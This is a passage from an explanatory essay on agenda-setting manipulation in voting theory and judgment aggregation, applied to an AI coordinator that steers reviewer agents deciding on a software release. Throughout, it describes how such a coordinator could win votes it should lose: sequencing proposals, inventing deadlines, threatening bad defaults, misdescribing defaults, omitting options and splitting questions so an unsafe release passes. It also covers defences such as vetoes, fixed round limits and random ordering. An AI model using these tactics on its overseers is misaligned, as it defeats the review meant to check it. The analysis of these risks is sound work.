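Manipulation is a much bigger worry when a decision involves several quantities. Each plan is then again a point in space, and voters judge it by its distance from their ideal points. Ali and colleagues prove that with three or more dimensions, the decision is manipulable for almost every arrangement of ideal points. The exceptions are coincidences, such as four ideal points lying in the same plane when the decision has three dimensions.

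The proof in three dimensions starts from any plan other than the setter's ideal and changes it in two small steps. The first step is sideways, at right angles to the direction of the ideal. In three dimensions the sideways directions fill a plane, and except by coincidence, a majority favors some direction in that plane. If the ideal is 10 units away, a sideways step of 1 unit leaves the setter about 10.05 units from it, a loss of only 0.05. Halving the step roughly halves the voters' gain but cuts the setter's loss to about a quarter. If the sideways step is small enough, a tiny second step towards the ideal can therefore make up for the setter's loss without losing the majority's support. Both the setter and the majority then prefer the new plan.

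With two dimensions, the sideways directions form a single line. Some plans are already the middle voter's favourite point on that line, so no sideways step from them can win a majority. Manipulability always fails in two dimensions if the setter's ideal lies outside the area enclosed by the voters' ideals. A coordinator that wanted an extreme combination of user share and rerun tests might therefore get stuck. It could get past this by adding a third item, such as the number of days before the wider release. Ali and colleagues note that this can help the setter even when the default on the extra issue is already what the setter wants.

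The result also covers groups whose members nearly agree. If the voters' ideals lie close together and the setter's lies far away, a setter with a fixed list can reach only plans near the starting default, but one that proposes in real time can still reach its own ideal, given enough rounds. This is a concern for committees of AI agents, which often share a model and may differ only slightly. Exact copies with identical preferences would be safe, because their shared ideal is a Condorcet winner. The theorem does apply to near-copies, but the improvements the setter can offer them could be tiny, so it would probably need very many rounds and voters who care about very small differences.

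### Side payments

The setter can also manipulate decisions when it can move benefits between voters. Suppose three voters hold 40, 30 and 20 units of a budget and the setter holds 10. The setter proposes to take the first voter's 40 units for itself in the first round, the second voter's 30 in the second, and the third voter's 20 in the third. At each stage the first two voters expect to end with nothing whether they accept or reject. If they break ties in the setter's favour, every proposal passes and the setter ends with all 100 units.

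Ali and colleagues obtain this result without assuming that ties always favour the setter, as long as each voter breaks the same tie the same way every time. If voters may break ties differently from one round to the next, there are equilibria in which the setter never gets everything. For decisions with this kind of transfer, the number of rounds that guarantees the setter its favourite is

$$\left\lceil \frac{n}{n-q} \right\rceil$$

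where $n$ is the number of voters, $q$ is the number of votes a proposal needs, and the brackets mean rounding up. Five reviewers deciding by simple majority give the setter everything in three rounds. Requiring four votes out of five raises the number to five rounds, which is a delay more than a defence.

An AI coordinator could have something to offer the voting agents, since orchestrators assign work and some could also divide a budget of computing time between agents. A share of that budget would be a side payment only if the agents' goals made them want it. A reviewer that cares only about the quality of the release has no reason to trade its vote for computing time.

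### Three things that defeat it

The theorem fails if there is a stopping point that the setter dislikes. Ali and colleagues change the majorities in their example so that x beats both w and z, w beats y, y beats z, and z beats w. The setter still likes w best, but no majority will replace x with w. If the process starts from z, it now ends at x however many rounds there are, because everyone knows that the setter would propose x in the last round if z were still in place.

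Requiring coordinators to publish their list of proposals in advance can protect voters, but it can also leave them worse off. In the original example, it would have held the setter to x. With the new majorities, a fixed list gets the setter a better outcome than choosing in real time. The setter can announce w first and y second, and the reviewers accept w because rejecting it would lead to y. This threat works only because the setter has committed to proposing y. If it could choose again after the first vote, it would propose x instead, and the reviewers know that. Publishing the list therefore cannot replace a check on which options are on it.

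A veto is more dependable. If every proposal needs a majority that includes one particular reviewer, the group in the original example never reaches w, whichever reviewer has the veto. If documentation has it, the group stays at z. If compliance has it, the group moves to y and stops, and if security has it, the group moves to x. But each of these results favours the reviewer with the veto, and under a rule of unanimity the group would stay at z.

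Fuad Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, observed both effects. Each game had three groups, and a language model acted as the representative of every group, with orders to win as much as it could for that side. One representative chose the final offer and, unlike a coordinator, also voted on it. In games with conflicting interests, GPT-4.1 passed 15 of 24 offers under majority rule, and all 15 left some group worse off than no deal. Under unanimity it passed only two of 24, and both benefited every group. In later unanimity games with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, the representative whose group would have lost points rejected the offer all 83 times. These agents used the veto reliably when they could see the payoffs, but each game had a single final offer, so the experiment provides little evidence about a setter that returns with one proposal after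 another.

The third obstacle is the lack of a deadline. Suppose talks end only when the coordinator re-proposes the current default or the reviewers reject a proposal. In the original example, w would then be permanent once accepted, and x would always lead to w. A majority prefers y to w, so once y is the default, the reviewers refuse both x and w. Starting from z, the coordinator can get no further than y because it cannot promise to stop at x. With a fixed last round, it can make that promise because there is no time left for another change.

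Ali and colleagues prove that more rounds never hurt the coordinator as long as their number is finite, and that having no limit is never better for it than having one round. Having no limit can be worse. For example, starting from y, the coordinator would get x in a single round but be left with y in open-ended talks. This gives it a reason to invent a deadline. Uncertainty about when talks will end does not protect the voters much if the end date becomes known early enough. In decisions with side payments, three rounds' notice is enough under simple majority.

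### How well the model fits AI coordinators

Software teams commonly limit the number of rounds to save time and computing costs. A limit that the coordinator cannot change provides the deadline the theorem requires. A coordinator that could add rounds at will would have less influence over forward-looking reviewers, but more chances to steer sincere ones.

The model also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. This is unrealistic for a human committee, but less so for software. A coordinator may have read every review, and if it can start copies of the reviewers with the same instructions, it can test a proposal on them before making it. Its predictions would be imperfect, but mistakes do less harm when it chooses each proposal after seeing the last vote. A failed proposal leaves the default unchanged, and the coordinator can try another if there are rounds left.

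In orchestrated systems, where everything passes through one agent, that agent commonly has the sole right to propose, but a designer can let others propose too. Who proposes last then matters a great deal. Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, in *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting*, studied a procedure in which people take turns making proposals and each successful proposal replaces the ones before it. In some familiar kinds of decision about dividing benefits, the last proposer was effectively a dictator, provided that enough people had a turn. In the release example, giving documentation the last of the three proposals would keep the group at z. This moves the power to documentation, but a coordinator that sets the order could take it back by giving the last turn to a reviewer that shares its preferences. Drawing the order at random after the reviews are in would prevent this.

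It is harder to say whether AI voters reason ahead. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) found leading models unreliable even in simple two-player games where nothing is hidden and a program can calculate the best move. The strategic-voting benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues covers a related skill but so far includes only baselines for judging models, not results from them. A realistic committee may well contain some agents that look ahead and others that don't.

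Ali and colleagues suspect that the setter's power over such mixed groups depends on the details, and their example supports this. Suppose one reviewer is sincere, and the other two know this and reason ahead. If security is sincere, the coordinator still gets w. If compliance is sincere, the coordinator can get only x, because compliance never votes to move from y or z to x or w, and security rejects x as long as a later vote could replace it with w. If documentation is sincere, the coordinator gets only y. One naive voter can therefore protect a group that would lose out if everyone were sophisticated. A designer could not rely on this, because it depends on which reviewer is naive and on that reviewer's preferences.

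Real AI setters have so far performed much worse than the one in the theorem. In Fuad Ali's last set of games, the Qwen proposer was told to maximise its own group's payoff and reminded that it needed all three votes. It reached agreement in only 6 of 60 games, because it kept making offers that another group was bound to reject. When the display also showed how many groups would gain from each plan, it reached agreement in 31, though it had all the information it needed in both versions. A program can easily compute that count, and it can just as easily compute a setter's favourite improvement from known rankings, so a setter's poor judgement is weak protection against steering.

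Models may also ask for less than they could get. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people, several leading language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same trading games. The statistical agents gained the most value by making aggressive proposals, which others often refused. The language models made cautious, generous proposals that other models usually accepted. This generosity is some reassurance about the models' aims in 2025, but a high acceptance rate alone would not be, because the coordinator that takes the reviewers from z to w wins every vote.

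## Deciding which options reach the vote

A coordinator that can make a series of proposals can move a group far from its starting point, but a coordinator with a single proposal can also get much of what it wants if the alternative is bad enough. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled a public official who proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a default budget takes effect. The official knows what the voters want and tries to spend as much as possible.

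### One proposal against a default

Suppose the reviewers must decide how many hours of computing time to spend testing the release. The median reviewer, who has as many colleagues wanting more hours as wanting fewer, wants $m = 60$ hours. If the proposal fails, the team keeps the $q = 20$ hours it has already booked. The coordinator wants $s$ hours, more than 60. Preferences are symmetric, so each reviewer prefers whichever of two options is closer to their ideal.

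The default is 40 hours below the median reviewer's ideal, so that reviewer will accept anything up to 40 hours above it, which is 100. Reviewers who want more than 60 hours will accept 100 too, and together they make a majority. If indifferent reviewers vote yes, as Romer and Rosenthal assume, the proposal that passes is

$$\min(s,\; 2m - q)$$

A coordinator that wants 80 hours gets 80, and one that wants 200 gets 100.

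| Default | Highest proposal that passes | Excess over the median reviewer's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 | 80 | 20 |
| 20 | 100 | 40 |
| 0 | 120 | 60 |

Each hour taken off the default lets the coordinator get one more hour approved. The median reviewer prefers 60 hours, so the coordinator's proposal of 100 is no better for them than the default of 20. A proposal of 60 hours would beat both in a vote, but the reviewers cannot choose it because only the coordinator can make proposals.

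Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more spending voters will approve for a new one, although the sensible size of the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can get approval for a bridge so expensive that every voter would prefer a cheaper one. They also conclude, while admitting that it looks perverse, that most voters may be better off if an official can levy some tax without asking them, because the official can then no longer threaten them with no service at all. For the same reason, they doubt that "zero-base" budgeting, in which programmes periodically have to justify all their funding from scratch, would restrain agencies that control their own proposals.

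In their model, the law fixes the default, which is what happens if voters reject a proposal, but a software coordinator may be able to write the default itself. It could tell voters "if you reject this, the current version stays up for another week" or "if you reject this, we cancel the release." The proposal would be the same, but the alternatives would be very different, and a coordinator that wanted approval would do better with the second.

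The limit of 100 hours also depends on voters knowing what the proposal contains. Lupia (1992) gives conditions under which any uncertainty among voters leaves them choosing between the default and the setter's favourite option. Intuitively, a setter has little reason to moderate a proposal if voters cannot tell that it is moderate.

### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon's school districts provided an unusually good test. They had to hold a referendum to spend more than a legal limit, and that limit became the default if the referendum failed. The law based the limit on the district's 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year. Decades later, some districts therefore had a comfortable default and others had almost nothing, for reasons that had little to do with what their voters wanted by then.

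In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) analysed 111 districts that held budget referendums for the 1971–72 school year. The average first proposal was $957 per student. They estimated that a district needed about $211 per student to keep its schools open, and that districts whose default budget, the one they would have if the vote failed, was just below that amount proposed 14.3% more than districts just above it. The standard error implies a range of roughly 4% to 25%. The threat of closure was credible because some districts that failed to pass a budget had closed their schools for several months.

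Voters responded to the default they thought they had. Districts also received state grants averaging $229 per student, which they would have kept after a failed referendum. The grants alone would have put nearly every district above the threshold, but voters acted as if about 97% of the grant money did not exist. Ladha and colleagues estimated that each dollar of state aid added a dollar to proposed spending and did not reduce local taxes, which raised proposals by about 30%. A coordinator that describes the default to voters could mislead them in the same way, deliberately or through carelessness.

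Above the line, the data fit the simple formula less well. A 10% higher default was associated with a proposal about 2% higher, whereas the formula predicts a lower one. Romer and Rosenthal had worked out in 1979 that the effect could go either way if the setter doesn't know who will turn out to vote. The Oregon figures therefore support the claim that a disastrous default gives a setter leverage more strongly than the claim that each dollar cut from the default adds a dollar to the result.

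A later change in the law supports this reading. From 1987 to 1990, the default was at least the previous year's spending, and *The twilight of the setter?* by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this sharply limited officials' ability to use the default as a threat. But officials do not all exploit the power equally. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992) examined 544 districts in New York state and found that large districts behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small ones made proposals closer to what the median voter wanted.

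### The European Commission

The European Commission is an agenda setter without a vote on a much larger scale. The European Union can normally pass a law only if the Commission has proposed it. Ministers from the member states vote on the proposal in the Council, where the Commission has no vote, and for most laws the European Parliament must also agree. The Council can usually accept a proposal by a qualified majority (55% of the governments representing 65% of the EU's population). It generally needs unanimity to amend one against the Commission's wishes.

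Political scientists disagree about how much power this gives the Commission. In the 1990s Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis stressed that the Council could accept a proposal by qualified majority, while a single government that liked the proposal could block any amendment. The Commission could therefore choose its favourite among all the laws that a qualified majority would prefer to the existing one. Andrew Moravcsik, who studied the negotiations over the EU's treaties, thought that governments could find compromises and broker deals without the Commission's help. Governments can also ask the Commission for a proposal, and many proposals begin that way.

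The rules have changed too. Under the procedure that now applies to most laws, negotiators for the Council and the Parliament can agree on a joint text at the last stage, and the Council can then approve it by qualified majority even if the Commission objects. Tsebelis and Garrett themselves concluded that this had weakened the Commission. The Commission can still decline to propose a law, which helps most when it prefers the existing law.

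Requiring a qualified majority restrains the coordinator. In the testing example, suppose a proposal needed more than a simple majority, so that the decisive vote belonged to a reviewer who wanted 45 hours. The most that could pass would fall from 100 hours to $2 \times 45 - 20 = 70$. However, proposals that most reviewers want may also fail.

### Several options on one ballot

Whoever writes the ballot can still decide the result even when it gives voters several options. Suppose a larger panel of nine reviewers votes honestly on the release by plurality, meaning each reviewer names one option and the one with the most votes wins.

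| Number of reviewers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Release to all | Release to a few | Hold |
| 2 | Release to a few | Release to all | Hold |
| 4 | Hold | Release to a few | Release to all |

If the coordinator lists only releasing to all and holding, releasing to all wins by five votes to four. If it adds releasing to a few, two voters switch to that option from releasing to all. Holding then wins with four votes, ahead of releasing to all with three and releasing to a few with two. As with the Borda count, adding a losing option has changed the winner.

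| Options on the ballot | Votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| All, hold | 5–4 | Release to all |
| Few, hold | 5–4 | Release to a few |
| All, few | 3–6 | Release to a few |
| All, few, hold | 3–2–4 | Hold |

The coordinator can therefore get any of the three results. When the vote uses the complete list, which looks the fairest, the winner is the option that loses to both of the others in a direct vote. Releasing to a few comes last in that vote, even though it is the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats each of the others in a direct vote.

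Instant-runoff voting has a similar weakness. With all three options listed, it eliminates releasing to a few, whose two votes then go to releasing to all, and releasing to all wins. If the coordinator removes holding, which was losing anyway, releasing to a few wins by six votes to three. If the options are compared in pairs instead, the coordinator can change the result with these nine reviewers only by leaving out the winner.

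### Why computational difficulty is weak protection

In *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (1987; journal version 1992), Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick asked how much calculation such interference takes. They imagined a chair who knows every voter's preferences and wants a particular candidate to win. The chair can add candidates, remove them or split them into preliminary rounds, and can add, remove or split up voters in similar ways. *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting* (2012) distinguishes this "constructive" control from "destructive" control, in which the chair only wants to stop a candidate from winning.

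How easily a chair can steer a vote by adding or removing options depends on the voting rule. Consider a rule that elects the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other option head to head, and elects nobody if there isn't one. The chair cannot make a losing option win by adding others, because the options it failed to beat are still there. But the chair can easily make a favourite win by deleting every option that beats or ties with it, which takes one pass through the list. *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (2025) describes this rule as immune to constructive control (making a chosen option win) by adding candidates but vulnerable to control by deleting them. The rule is not immune to destructive control (preventing an option from winning) by adding candidates, since a new option that beats the Condorcet winner stops it from winning.

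Plurality is harder to control because the chair's removals interact. When the chair removes an option, its supporters move to their next choices, some of which may be dangerous rivals to the chair's favorite. Whether the removal helps therefore depends on which other options the chair also removes. Computer scientists have proved that finding the right set is NP-hard, so every known method that always works can take time that grows extremely fast with the size of the problem. Bartholdi and colleagues concluded that some voting rules a chair could control in principle are resistant in practice because the calculation takes too long.

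NP-hardness gives a small committee little protection, because a computer can check every possible list of options. With ten options that the coordinator may include or leave out, there are 1,024 possible lists, and with 20 there are about a million. A program that checks a billion lists a second would finish either almost instantly. It would need about 36 years for 60 options, but few committees choose among that many. The problem is easy because there are few options, not because there are few voters. For Copeland's method, which scores options by the rivals they beat, *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* reports that control by deleting candidates is already NP-complete, and therefore NP-hard, with six voters.

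NP-hardness also describes the worst case, so it doesn't rule out a method that works quickly on most elections, and a chair needs to solve only its own. *Weighted Electoral Control* (2013) notes that many cases of such problems are solvable in practice, and that the hardness often disappears if preferences are nearly single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Many real elections seem to come close to this pattern, as would a vote on how many users should get a release.

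A coordinator that has read the reviews may have almost as much information as the chair in these models. It may also write new options, whereas the chair can add only candidates from a fixed reserve.

### An AI mediator that writes the options

Several systems now use a language model to write the proposals. In *Coalition Formation Demo*, each agent's ideal policy is a single sentence, and the agents vote on proposals against a status quo. An agent votes yes if the proposal is closer to its ideal than the status quo is, according to a numerical measure of sentence similarity. If there is no majority, the program selects two agents and a language model writes a compromise between their ideals as the next proposal. The program guarantees that everyone in the winning coalition prefers the result to the status quo. This is a modest guarantee, because a proposal they barely prefer to the status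 quo would also meet it.

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built to find common ground between people who disagree about politics. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. It works as follows:

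1. Opinions. Each member of a small group, typically five people, privately writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. Candidate statements. A language model reads the opinions and writes a number of possible group statements, for instance 32.
3. Predicted rankings. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the candidates.
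4. Selection. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the statements that do best go to the group. The people then rank these themselves, and the same rule picks the winner.
5. Critique. Each person privately writes what is wrong with the winning statement.
6. Revision. The machine writes new candidates from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques, and repeats the selection. The group ranks the revised statements and finally chooses between the best revised statement and the first winner.

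Near-identical statements don't split the vote under this voting rule, so it avoids the problem in the plurality example. But people rank only the statements that do best in a simulated election, where a model predicts their votes. If the model wrongly predicts that they will dislike a statement, they never see it.

The main comparison was between the machine and human mediators. In each of 75 six-person groups, one randomly chosen member received some training and wrote a statement for the others, earning a bonus whenever they preferred it. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer on average, but participants still agreed with them more after Tessler and colleagues accounted for length. The mediators were not professionals, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine compares with an experienced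 mediator.

In three other sets of groups, people chose the revised statement over the first winner 64% to 68% of the time. They also preferred revisions that used the critiques to ones written without them, so they were not just choosing the latest version.

People's views also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the shares of a group on each side of a question, and this difference grew by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions showed no such change. An exploratory analysis found a similar shift when a human mediator's statement won, so having a single statement written for the whole group may matter more than who writes it.

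A mediator could bring people together by ignoring the minority. To check this, Tessler and colleagues measured where each text lay between the two sides of the question. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Opinion still tended to move towards the majority. Among discussions that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in 29% to 32% and the minority in 20% to 26%.

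The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. On five of nine questions, opinion shifted in a consistent direction across groups. For example, the share that wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. A slanted mediator could cause such a pattern, so the researchers tested whether groups that received more slanted statements moved further in that direction, and found no evidence that they did. This counts against a bias that varied from group to group, but it is a weaker test for a slant that all the groups received equally. The researchers also never gave the mediator a leaning and then reversed it, so the experiments do not measure a coordinator effect.

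### Assessments since 2024

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), written by the machine's developers, separates three steps that have to be fair: writing the candidate statements, predicting how each person would rank them, and counting. Counting is the easiest to inspect, because anyone can read the rule. Prediction may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to express their views. The 2024 system had no mechanism to make the candidate statements diverse or representative, and only prevented the model from suggesting exactly the same statement twice.

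If all 32 candidates for the release proposed either releasing to a few or holding, one of them would win even if the count were fair and most reviewers wanted to release to all. Reviewers can complain in their critiques that an option is missing, but the same model decides how to use the complaint. The developers suggest measuring how well the candidates cover the group's range of opinion, but they admit that the measure is imperfect because a good compromise may be something nobody proposed.

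Their paper also warns that with very large groups, a machine designed to maximise approval might produce short, bland statements. Other critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) discusses Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with the independence that deliberation is meant to protect. In Volpe's reading, Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. The same work describes Palomo Hernández's point that the target, the training data and the counting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. A statement written to win approval leaves out divisive options, which may be the ones the group most needs to decide.

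Who takes part also affects the list of options, because the machine builds its candidates from the opinions it receives. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, their views will be missing from the list.

One alternative is to let the voters write the options. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Any agent can add a statement if it thinks an important position is missing. All the agents rank the statements, and the site combines the rankings using the Schulze method. The site's developers say the Habermas Machine uses the same method. They had expected their design to do badly, since an agent might write statements to win rather than to represent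 its user.

One experiment compared the website with nine other methods on ten deliberations. Two language models judged whether each method's statement represented each agent's user better than a statement that a model wrote in a single attempt. The website's winning statements were better in 62% of clear-cut cases according to one judge and 93% according to the other. When a model wrote 15 varied candidates for the agents to rank, the figures were 24% and 36%. The website kept most of its advantage when its rankings were counted differently, so its usual counting rule, the Schulze method, does not explain most of that advantage.

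This is some evidence that it matters who writes the options, but it is far from conclusive, because the website's statements had accumulated over weeks while the model wrote its candidates in one go. The judges could also disagree sharply. When Low and colleagues told the single-attempt model to be specific, one judge thought the new statement represented users better than the ordinary version in 26% of cases, and the other in 87%. Both agreed that the new statement was much easier to act on. A one-line change to a coordinator's instructions can therefore turn the same opinions into a quite different proposal, and there may be no agreed way to decide which proposal is fairer.

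Letting agents write the options doesn't guarantee variety either. In the most extreme case on the website, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase. Users could correct their agents at any time, but of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site, only eight had revised one.

### A guarantee for the list

Generative social choice tries to guarantee that a list of statements represents the people it is for. Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues developed it, and Low and colleagues describe it as a theoretical foundation for AI mediation. Suppose $n$ people are to get a list of $k$ statements. Fish and colleagues assign each person $i$ to one statement on the list, $\omega(i)$, with about $n/k$ people for each statement. With 100 people and five statements, that is 20 people each. Write $u_i(\alpha)$ for how strongly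 person $i$ would endorse statement $\alpha$. The list meets the guarantee if there is no group $S$ of at least $n/k$ people, no possible statement $\alpha$ and no level $\theta$ for which

$$u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta > u_i(\omega(i)) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } S$$

If 20 people each rate their assigned statement below some level, such as 7 out of 10, then there is no single statement that all 20 would rate at or above that level. This includes statements that are not on the list, so leaving an option out does not excuse a failure to meet this condition.

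The method builds the list one statement at a time. It asks a language model for the statement that 20 people would endorse most strongly, judged by the least enthusiastic of the 20. It then assigns those people to that statement, sets them aside and repeats the process with the rest. Suppose 20 people still had a valid complaint about a missing statement. In the round when the method first set one of them aside, all 20 were still available, so the model could have written the missing statement, which each of them would have rated at least 7. It would have chosen another only if all 20 people assigned to that one rated it at least 7. The person set aside must therefore rate a listed statement at least 7, which contradicts the complaint.

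The proof assumes that the model can accurately predict how strongly each person would endorse any statement, including new ones, and can find the best statement for a given group among everything that anyone could write. If the predictions are wrong, the guarantee covers the predicted opinions, not the real ones. If the model never generates the option of switching off the risky feature, or has instructions to avoid suggesting it, the proof fails at the step that assumes the model could have written the missing statement. Twenty participants who agree on a better statement have shown that the list falls short, but nobody can check every possible statement to prove that it doesn't.

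A representative list also leaves a coordinator some control over a vote that follows. In the example of the nine reviewers, suppose that the ballot has room for two of the three options and that each reviewer gives their first, second and third choices 3, 2 and 1 points. A complaint needs at least five reviewers, and no five share a complaint about any pair of options, so every pair meets the guarantee. Releasing to a few wins whenever it is on the ballot, but if the coordinator leaves it off, releasing to all beats holding. The guarantee concerns how well the list reflects what people think and does not require the list to include the option that would beat all the others.

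## Splitting a question into parts

A complete and fair list of options doesn't determine which question the voters answer. Orchestrators routinely break a task into sub-questions and combine the answers, and how they do this can decide the result. Suppose the company will ship a release only if it is safe, and everyone agrees that "safe" means the tests are valid and found no dangerous ability. Three reviewers read the same evidence and disagree.

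| Reviewer | The tests are valid | They found no dangerous ability | The release is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Performance | Yes | No | No |
| Compliance | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The group's answer is "safe" if the coordinator asks about the two parts and draws the conclusion itself, but "not safe" if it asks only whether the release is safe. The coordinator effect is 1 even though every reviewer is consistent and votes honestly.

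Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts. On a panel of three judges, one majority may find that a contract was valid and a different majority that the defendant breached it, while most of the judges still find the defendant not liable. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group uses premise-based voting if it lets the votes on the parts decide the outcome, and conclusion-based voting if it votes directly on the whole question.

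More parts make the conflict worse. Suppose a release must pass five checks, and each of five specialist reviewers finds a fatal fault in its own area that the other four miss. Each check passes four votes to one, so under premise-based voting the group declares the release safe, although all five reviewers believe it is unsafe.

When a proposal must meet every requirement, voting on each one separately can turn a no into a yes but never the reverse, because any majority that accepts the whole proposal also accepts each part. A coordinator that wants to ship can therefore gain by splitting the question. When any one of several conditions is enough, splitting has the opposite effect and can only turn a yes into a no. For example, if a release may go ahead when its bugs are minor or when a later patch could fix them, separate votes can reject both conditions even though most reviewers accept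 one or the other.

The coordinator can also choose how finely to split the question. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, point out that premise-based voting can give different answers at different levels of detail. Suppose the tests count as valid if either the automated suite or the manual checks were sound. Security trusts only the automated suite, performance trusts only the manual checks, and compliance trusts neither. Voting on each separately, the reviewers reject both by two to one, which makes the tests invalid and the release "not safe". The same three reviewers therefore reach "not safe" when they vote on the whole question, "safe" when it is split into two parts, and "not safe" again when it is split into three.

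If three reviewers answered the two original questions by tossing coins, the votes on the parts would conflict with the vote on the whole in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9%. In very large groups the figure would approach 25%. Real reviewers don't answer at random, so these numbers are only a baseline.

### Why a better voting rule does not remove the problem

List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two independent statements and whether both are true. No rule for combining their answers can meet all of these conditions:

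- It works for every combination of views, as long as each person's own answers are complete and logically consistent.
- It gives every person the same weight.
- It treats every statement alike, so that the group's answer to each depends only on people's answers to that statement, and in the same way for all of them.
- The group's answers are complete and consistent, and include whatever follows from them.

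The three reviewers show why. The statements "the tests are valid", "they found no dangerous ability" and "the release is not safe" each have two supporters, so a rule that treats people and statements alike must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is contradictory, and so is rejecting them, because the group would then be saying that the tests are invalid, that they found a dangerous ability, and that the release is safe.

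A group can escape by giving up one of the conditions. Premise-based voting gives up the equal treatment of statements. Letting each specialist decide its own part gives up equal weight, and would stop the release with five fatal faults. A high threshold gives up completeness. With $k$ statements to judge, the group stays consistent if it accepts only those with support from more than

$$\frac{k-1}{k}$$

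of its members. For the three statements in the table that means more than two thirds, so three reviewers would have to be unanimous and the group would reach no answer on anything.

The problem also disappears if the reviewers can be placed in a single order so that, on every statement, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. With an odd number of reviewers, the majority then always agrees with the middle reviewer, and because that reviewer's answers are consistent, so are the majority's. A panel that disagrees only about how strict to be might fit this pattern, but specialists who each find a different fault would not.

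In premise-based voting, someone has to decide which statements count as premises, and List and Pettit note that no independent criterion identifies them. For example, a reviewer who is confident that the release is dangerous may reasonably start from "not safe" and infer that the tests missed something. In an orchestrated system, the coordinator chooses the premises.

### When earlier answers bind later ones

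Groups often settle questions one at a time and stick to their earlier decisions. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002, a working paper that became a journal article in 2004) models this procedure. The group accepts whatever its earlier answers imply about a statement, and otherwise follows the majority. The three reviewers can then end up in three different positions.

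| Order of questions | First answer | Second answer | Answer that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, ability, safety | Tests valid | No dangerous ability found | Safe |
| Safety, tests, ability | Not safe | Tests valid | Dangerous ability found |
| Safety, ability, tests | Not safe | No dangerous ability found | Tests not valid |

The last answer in each row contradicts two of the three reviewers. Depending on the row, the company ships the release, looks for a way to remove a dangerous ability, or runs the tests again. Earlier sections covered the order of votes between rival options. Here the statements are not rivals, and the coordinator can steer the result because they are logically linked.

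The order of votes can even override a unanimous view. In List's example, each of three members of a government wants to raise spending on two of three items (education, health care and defence), and each item has two supporters. All three members oppose a tax increase, but they agree that raising all three budgets would require one. If they vote on taxes first, they reject a tax increase and later have to refuse one of the spending increases. If they vote on spending first, they approve all three increases and must then raise taxes.

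List proved that the order in which a group takes up questions can determine whether it accepts a statement or its opposite exactly when the majority's separate answers cannot all be true together. A coordinator therefore cannot reverse an answer by changing the order if the group's majority views are consistent. But any rule that gives everyone equal weight and always produces a complete set of answers will depend on the order for at least one combination of views.

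Voters can exploit the procedure as well. In the first order in the table, the performance reviewer thinks the release is unsafe but can see that the group is about to call it safe. By falsely voting that the tests are invalid, it can make the group conclude that the release is unsafe.

A single agent with inconsistent inclinations can also reach different conclusions when it considers the same propositions in a different order. *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) uses List's model to explain how the presentation of a problem can change one person's answer by changing the order in which the person considers the background propositions. The same could happen to a language model that works through sub-questions in sequence and treats its earlier answers as settled.

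### What it costs to make the list of questions irrelevant

*Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) begins with the chair of a central bank who wants the board to conclude that prices will rise. Only one of three members believes they will. The chair removes the question of whether prices will rise and asks instead whether the economy will grow and whether growth would cause inflation. A different majority says yes to each question, and together the two answers imply that prices will rise.

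Dietrich asked which voting rules are immune to this kind of manipulation, assuming that voters' opinions don't change with the list of questions. He left open whether the person who sets the list has a vote, so his results apply to a coordinator without one. He defined three levels of immunity.

| Immunity | What a different list of questions cannot change | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | The group's answer to any question that is on both lists | Judging each question separately, and keeping answers compatible when the list grows |
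| Full | Any answer that both lists settle, directly or by implication | Also judging every implied statement separately |
| Focal | Any such answer that all the voters share | Adopting one voter's complete set of answers, though not always the same voter's |

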